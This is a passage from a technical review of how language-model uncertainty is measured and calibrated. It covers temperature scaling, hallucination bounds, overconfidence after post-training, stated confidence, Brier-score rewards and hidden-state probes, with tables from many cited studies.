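The last row is a simple relevance-weighted score, exp(Σ wᵢ log pᵢ), where the weights wᵢ add up to one. One way to set the weights is to delete each token in turn and measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "the" changes little, so "the" gets a small weight, while "Royal" gets a large one. This method needs a second model to compare meanings, and the result depends on how well that model compares them.

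Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token:

(1/n) Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the entropy over the vocabulary at token i.

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 16 alternatives share the other 0.5 equally, the entropy is 3 bits. The chosen token's probability, and therefore the perplexity, is the same in both cases. But the alternatives may all be synonyms, in which case the extra entropy is no reason to doubt the answer.

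Many commercial services hide token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists token probabilities among the methods that do not work with black-box access, where a user sees only the text. If a service reveals only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, a user can compute perplexity but not entropy.

### Temperature scaling

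Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence after training. A model first computes a logit, a score that can be any number, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the same temperature that controls random sampling, but here a developer chooses it to make confidence match accuracy. With logits of 2 and 0, the first option has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1. Raising T to 2 halves the logits to 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73.

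To fit T, the developer follows three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled questions that it did not see in training, and record the logits.
2. For each candidate T, divide the logits by T, apply the softmax, and compute the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right option.
3. Keep the T with the lowest loss and use it for new questions.

Suppose a model produces logits of 2 and 0 for the two options on each of 100 questions, and the option with the higher logit is correct on 73 of them.

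| T | Confidence | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 bits |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.84 bits |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.86 bits |

The loss is lowest at about T = 2, where confidence equals accuracy. Accuracy stays at 73% because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the model still picks the same options.

Temperature scaling can, however, change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose the options for one question have probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and the probability for another question is split between two options, at 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.43 and 0.55, so the model is now more confident on the second question. This reordering can change AUROC slightly when questions have more than two options.

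Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a single best temperature T exists as long as the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the method makes the model more confident without limit. This is a risk with small held-out sets, and one remedy is to forbid values of T below 1. They also show that log probabilities work as well as logits, which helps when a service provides only probabilities. They trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated.

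### From image classifiers to BERT

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that newer, more accurate neural networks were not well calibrated, unlike the small networks that researchers had studied in 2005. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, against 0.049 for an older five-layer design. Temperature scaling cut the larger network's error to 0.013. A more flexible method, which fits a weight for every pair of categories, raised the error from 0.165 to 0.255 because it had far too many weights for the amount of held-out data.

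The proposed explanation is that a network can keep lowering its log loss after it classifies nearly every training image correctly, by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's probabilities for new images got worse, as measured by log loss, even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, then tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, after fine-tuning both on three language tasks. On new examples from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, ECE was only 0.018 to 0.027, and temperature scaling lowered it to about 0.01. Both models had many more parameters than the older language models in the comparison, so size alone does not cause overconfidence.

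Temperature scaling did not work well when the temperature was fitted on easier data. One task was to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence, and its harder version, HellaSwag, contained examples built to mislead such models. RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSwag was 0.119, and scaling with the temperature fitted on the original task, 1.10, lowered it only to 0.112. The best temperature for HellaSwag would have been 2.77. Training RoBERTa towards 90% confidence in the right option, instead of 100%, lowered its ECE on HellaSwag to 0.021 but raised its ECE on the original task from 0.018 to 0.088.

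### Why pretraining tends to calibrate

Pretraining minimizes the log loss of each token in a large collection of text. If a passage continues with token v a fraction q(v) of the time, the expected loss is the entropy of q plus KL(q‖p), the divergence of the model's distribution p from q, so the loss is lowest when p = q.

Calibration is a much weaker requirement than matching every true probability, which no model does. Suppose a model assigns its answers a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would cut the average log loss from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. This improvement requires no new knowledge of the subject, so training should produce it.

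Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation. Let A be the set of texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. Let P(A) be the share of real text that falls in A, and Q(A) the share of the model's own text that does. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by s, and rescale so that the total is still one. The loss becomes

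L(s) = L(1) − P(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) Q(A)).

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is Q(A) − P(A). If the two shares differ, a slight change in s lowers the loss, so the shares must be equal once the model reaches a minimum.

The image classifiers also minimized log loss, so something else must explain their overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of classifiers often keep training while log loss on new data rises, because accuracy is still improving, whereas developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

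Pretraining calibrates a model to what appears in text, whether or not it is true. If nine in ten passages on a topic repeat a misconception, a perfect text predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.9.

### Calibration at the level of meanings

A model's next-token probabilities can be calibrated without making clear how confident the model is in an answer that can be worded many ways. To measure that confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and group them by meaning. They take the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence and check whether that group's answer is correct.

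Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if one kind of adjustment to its probabilities cannot lower its log loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer, by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. For example, it might lower the probability of the most likely answer whenever that probability is 70%.

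The theorem does not show that real models have reached this point. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. They also argue that the adjustment is easy to learn when a model can predict, before writing the first token, how often it will give each answer. They prove only weaker versions of these two steps, so the full explanation remains a conjecture.

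More than 650 evaluations tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, hard factual questions, school arithmetic and harder mathematics. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.

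Base models broke the pattern when they reasoned step by step, becoming underconfident on mathematics. The theory predicts such a break, because a model usually can't tell what a calculation will give until it has done it. If 30 of 50 reasoning chains reach the right result and the other 20 scatter over wrong ones, the confidence is only 0.6. When this happens on many questions, the most common answer is almost always right, so accuracy is well above confidence.

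As a further check, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers directly from the question. Models whose answers were easy to predict tended to be well calibrated. A developer could use this check without knowing the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only questions similar to the training text, and they expect it to fail on a test built around common human misconceptions.

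### Why a calibrated text predictor produces falsehoods

A well-calibrated language model can still make false statements, and for some facts it must. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof uses an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a random sample occur exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be absent from the sample. A calibrated predictor must reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

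With n training documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

falsehood rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F / W − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts of this kind that appear exactly once in the documents, divided by the number of documents, n. F is the total number of facts of this kind, and W is the number of plausible falsehoods. If n is a million, M is 0.2, and W is a million times F, a perfectly calibrated model must produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the bound drops to 9%.

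The theorem assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact, that the documents contain no false statements, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Real training text contains errors, which can be expected to increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know".

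The bound has little bearing on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or on facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. Falsehoods are also not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is a poor predictor of ordinary text.

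The kind of calibration in the theorem concerns how often a model generates a statement, so the falsehoods need not have high probabilities. A model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it writes is probably wrong, but its low probability reflects this, so a score based on token probabilities can flag it.

### What post-training does

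Post-training usually combines fine-tuning on example conversations with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or a program rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early and much-cited comparison of calibration before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, but the final model was much less well calibrated.

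In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer models. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters A to D on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each post-trained model twice, first with the base model's plain prompt and then with the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

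| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

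On average, post-training added 0.13 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.03. In the chat format, both Gemma models have an ECE about equal to their error rate, as a model would if it gave every answer it chose a probability of nearly 1.

Training on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct results. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though accuracy improved. The test has only 30 problems, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

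Tao and colleagues found the opposite. They compared base, post-trained and reasoning versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and both post-training and reasoning improved calibration and ranking. The most likely explanation is that they used the inverse perplexity of the whole response, including a short piece of reasoning, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the answer's letter. Inverse perplexity depends mostly on how predictable the wording is, so it can move closer to the accuracy while the probability of the answer becomes less reliable. Tao and colleagues also left out responses that broke the required format, which may affect base models more.

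### Proposed causes and repairs

The reward itself explains much of the overconfidence. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, and the most it can learn is that the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it gives the first with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. Log loss would be lowest at p = 0.6. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model to commit fully to its best guess, and the information about how good the guess was disappears from the probability.

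Ma and colleagues argue that the best strategy puts all the probability on a single text, but other strategies can do equally well. If "the Royalists" and "the Cavaliers" both earn the full reward, any split of the probability between them earns the same.

A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models also suggests that the training objective affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version fine-tuned on example conversations, a form of training that still minimizes log loss. A third version, further trained with direct preference optimization to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was clearly less well calibrated.

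Other researchers blame the reward models that stand in for human judges during training. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that these models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts part of the blame on developers' priorities, because most developers optimize accuracy and never measure calibration.

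Temperature scaling is the simplest fix, and it can work well if post-training has exaggerated the model's confidence but its more confident answers are still more likely to be right. Plaut and colleagues, cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found some evidence of this in chat models, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were right. To fit the temperature, the developer needs labelled questions similar to those users will ask, as the HellaSwag result shows. Luo and colleagues avoid the need for labels by calibrating the post-trained model against its base model, which is better calibrated.

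Other methods improve calibration by changing how the model is trained. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that derives the reward from the model's own token-level confidence. The method improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. A more direct approach adds a penalty for miscalibration, such as the Brier score, to the reward for correct answers. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, two methods of this type reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Their theoretical analysis suggests that this happens because, once a model is overconfident, the changes that raise its accuracy tend to raise its confidence too.

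Ma and colleagues therefore have the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and they reward the reasoning and the confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training for correct answers alone. The method calibrates the stated confidence, but the reasoning tokens are still trained only for correctness.

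## Stated confidence and signals in hidden states

A user can ask a model how confident it is in an answer. This works even with services that hide token probabilities, and the stated confidence concerns the claim rather than its wording. But the reply is itself generated text, and a model may write "95%" because people often write such figures or because training rewarded it. A developer with access to the network can also look for signs of error in its hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

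### Three ways to ask

The simplest prompt requests an answer and a percentage. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several versions:

| Prompt | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Plain | Gives an answer and a confidence |
| Step by step | Reasons first, then gives both |
| Self-probing | Judges the finished answer in a separate chat |
| Multi-step | Gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and a program multiplies them |
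| Top-k | Gives k guesses with a probability for each |

With the multi-step prompt, three steps at 90% each give an overall confidence of 73%.

A model can also express doubt in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models choose from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They turned each phrase into a number using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen that phrase. When a model hedges in its own words ("I think it was the Royalists"), a second model can read the answer and score how certain it sounds.

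The third method, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It has three steps:

1. Sample an answer, such as "the Royalists".
2. Show the model the question with this answer and ask whether the answer is true or false.
3. Take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

If the service hides token probabilities, a program can repeat the second step and count how often the model replies "True".

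### Results from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them without post-training. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but their ratings were more accurate when the prompt first showed several other answers sampled from the same model. P(True) worked less well on scientific questions in Müller and colleagues' tests.

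Tian and colleagues tested five post-trained models on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions built around common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In their tests, stated confidence often had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' own probabilities. The services they used did not provide token probabilities, so they estimated an answer's probability from its share of ten samples. The table shows the ECE for two of the models.

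| Model and questions | Share of samples | One guess, stated confidence | Four guesses, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

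Most of the gain came from asking for four guesses, except on trivia. The idea came from the finding that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives. For Llama 2, calibration improved but ranking got worse on TriviaQA and SciQ. Stating confidence in words worked about as well as stating it in numbers, and reasoning step by step beforehand did not help.

Xiong and colleagues tested models on commonsense, arithmetic, law and ethics questions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. Better prompts lowered the calibration error but did little to help separate right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 for methods that use only text and 0.605 for methods with access to the model's probabilities. Xiong and colleagues call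 this gap narrow, though neither score is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their results don't really contradict Tian and colleagues', because a large calibration error can still be large after it is halved.

### Numbers and hedges in 80 models

Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedges in 80 models from 2025 and earlier, using the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. A single prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording where it was unsure, so all three estimates came from the same response. A separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedges after a program had removed the stated number.

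Averaged over all the models, hedges did best, with an ECE and an AUROC about 10% better than the runner-up's. But results differed widely between models, as these five rows show. Each cell lists the results for token probabilities, the stated number, and hedges, in that order.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.60 / 0.76 |
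| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.07 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.68 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84% | 0.04 / 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.73 |

Hedges lead by a wide margin only in the two smallest models, and part of that lead is an artefact. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge gave those responses low confidence, and many of them were wrong. In the other three rows, hedges and stated numbers are nearly level, and token probabilities have the lowest ECE. Tao and colleagues excluded responses that broke the format, which made up 17% of the total on average, and checked the judge only in a small experiment.

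Reasoning generally improved stated numbers and hedges as well as token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B, the ECE of the stated number fell from 0.228 to 0.099. Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning curbs overconfidence, but the model's average confidence may not have fallen. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 92.5% without reasoning and 94% with it. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore seems to have shrunk mainly because more answers were right. AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.73, which suggests that the stated numbers also became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

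High accuracy did not guarantee useful confidence estimates. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, and its stated numerical confidence had an ECE of only 0.075 but an AUROC of 0.58. Results also varied by subject, with the AUROC of hedges over 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

### Newer models

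Several 2026 studies suggest that stated confidence has improved, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat a human tester. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger model size, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

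The same model can be calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated, and its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models tested a month earlier had been overconfident, by up to 29 points. But when GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions as an agent in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its stated confidence was about 98% and it was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they hardly distinguished one answer from another. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of ratings and was close to calibrated in the easier version of that test.

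Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested stated confidence on much harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714, a fair result given that the model had already left out every problem it judged it would probably fail.

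*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that stated confidence fit the models' own decisions more closely in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in their predecessors when the models judged whether texts were faithful to a source. A close fit makes stated confidence more meaningful, but a model can still be consistently wrong.

### Rewarding an honest number

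Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence as part of reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

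p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For two candidates with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, the expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.16.

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The log score can't replace the Brier score, because its penalties have no limit. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even at an honest 50% confidence, while a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

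Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty about the answers. They tested the trained model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
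|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the model trained with the Brier term skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correct answers alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

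An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still high. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When it answered the same question several times, its confidences in the different answers should have added up to at most 1, since only one could be right. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1.

### What a model learns from such training

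The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions raises the question of what the training teaches. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. They used multiple-choice questions, which allowed them to compute two quantities exactly. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency was

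1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the options and M is their number. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random.

Accuracy and consistency can differ widely. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

The correlation between models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after, even though the test questions came from topics left out of the training. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training, because the first figure uses confidence that the model wrote as a number, while the second uses confidence from a small readout attached to the network.

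Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions, the more the trained confidence followed consistency. On arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialities, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model was very confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy when they judged science or medical questions.

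Yax and colleagues propose as an explanation that a network can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, but can learn where it tends to be wrong only from feedback on similar questions. If so, training a model to state its confidence will not reveal confident errors in subjects where it had no such feedback. The experiment tested only small models, compressed to 4 bits, that answered without reasoning. A model that reasons may find a contradiction and catch some errors that a quick guess at its own accuracy would miss.

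### Probing the hidden state

Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers for every token, known as the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from this list, such as whether the answer is right. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

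p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b))).

Building one takes three steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Fit the weights and the constant so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, usually by minimizing log loss.
3. For a new question, compute p from the hidden state.

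If the hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and p would be 0.73.

A probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but it requires access to the network and a set of answers marked correct or incorrect. Its success shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information.

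### Separating uncertainty from error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for more specific signals with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers (32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B), only a few of which are active at a time. Each number in the list, called a feature, is more likely than a number in the original hidden state to stand for one recognisable concept.

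Patel and colleagues took about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and kept the quarter with the lowest entropy over the options, which they called confident, and the quarter with the highest, which they called uncertain. They counted a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and as an error feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers. Some features met both conditions. They then switched features off to see what changed.

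| Feature more active with | Number in Llama | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Accuracy falls, by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Error only | 255 | Almost none |
| Both | 102 | Switching off a selected 55 raises accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cuts entropy by 75% |

The last result has a drawback. The remaining entropy is about that of a distribution with 96% probability on one option, so a model that is right 63% of the time would look almost certain of its answers, and its token probabilities would give users much less warning of errors.

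A classifier that predicted errors from just three of the features associated with both, taken from layer 18 of 32, had an AUROC of 0.787. When the system answered only if this classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right, compared with 62% when it answered everything. Offering the model "I don't know" as a fifth option worked much worse, as it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. On these questions, the entropy of the answer probabilities predicted errors slightly better than the three features, with an AUROC of 0.805, although the features are available earlier in the computation.

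The features associated only with error predicted errors hardly better than chance. This weakens the case for a separate signal for confident errors, but it isn't conclusive, because which features fall into this category depends heavily on how the questions are split. When Patel and colleagues split them at the median entropy instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in the category. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance.

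### Why earlier points should contain more

Liang and colleagues give a general reason to look inside the network. They consider four points of observation: component updates, hidden state, token probabilities and meanings. Each one after the first is a function of the one before it, and each step discards some information.

- The hidden state is the sum of the updates, and different updates can have the same sum, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 do.
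- The network rescales the hidden state before it computes token probabilities, so a state and its double give the same probabilities.
- Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

Anything computable from a later point is therefore also computable from an earlier one, but not the other way round. The argument is sound, but it concerns only what information exists, not what an estimator can find. A classifier that takes thousands of numbers as input has to learn which ones matter from a limited set of examples.

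To measure how much the earlier points add, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the main answer was correct. The first classifiers used only the meanings of that answer and 20 samples. Token probabilities, hidden states and component updates were then added one at a time. The table gives AUROC for two of their three models. PopQA consists of factual questions about people, places and works.

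| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
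| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |

Scores mostly rise down the table, as the argument predicts, but the gains are small. The largest total gain is about 0.04, and on multiple-choice questions it is about 0.01. In one column, adding component updates lowered the score. The classifier still had every earlier feature, so it must have used the available information less effectively.

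Hidden states helped most where the model was confident, which is where estimates based on spread are weakest. This is in some tension with Patel and colleagues' finding of error features that were nearly useless. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues' classifiers could combine the whole hidden state, while Patel and colleagues selected features one at a time. Hidden states also helped mainly on open questions, and Patel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions.

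### Probes on new kinds of question

Probes tend to fail when the questions differ from those they were trained on, which Liang and colleagues did not test. Damani and colleagues trained several methods on mathematics problems and then tested them on trivia, science and commonsense questions.

| Method | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other questions | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
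| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence, trained with the Brier term | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The separate classifier was the best of the three at ranking answers in mathematics but close to guessing elsewhere, so a classifier with more capacity does not solve the problem. The linear probe's drop of 0.12 is also much larger than the gain of at most 0.04 that Liang and colleagues got from looking further inside the model. Stated confidence lost less, perhaps because the model could reason about each new question before giving a number.

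Kadavath and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2022. They trained models to predict their chance of answering a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know", before seeing any particular answer. When the models were trained only on trivia, P(IK) still helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions a model could answer from those it could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a correct hint, even though the models had trained only on bare questions.

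One remedy is to train the probe to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, instead of correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with linear probes. Training requires many samples per question but no correctness labels. Afterwards, the probe needs only one pass through the network and can give an estimate before the model writes its first token. These probes detected false answers on new kinds of question better than probes trained on correctness.

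The results of Yax and colleagues suggest why. When they moved their readout to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The hidden state therefore seems to represent consistency in much the same way across subjects, so a probe for semantic entropy can rely on it. But semantic entropy is low when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, so even a perfect probe for it would miss those errors. A probe trained on correctness might catch them, but probably only if its training included similar questions.

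## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

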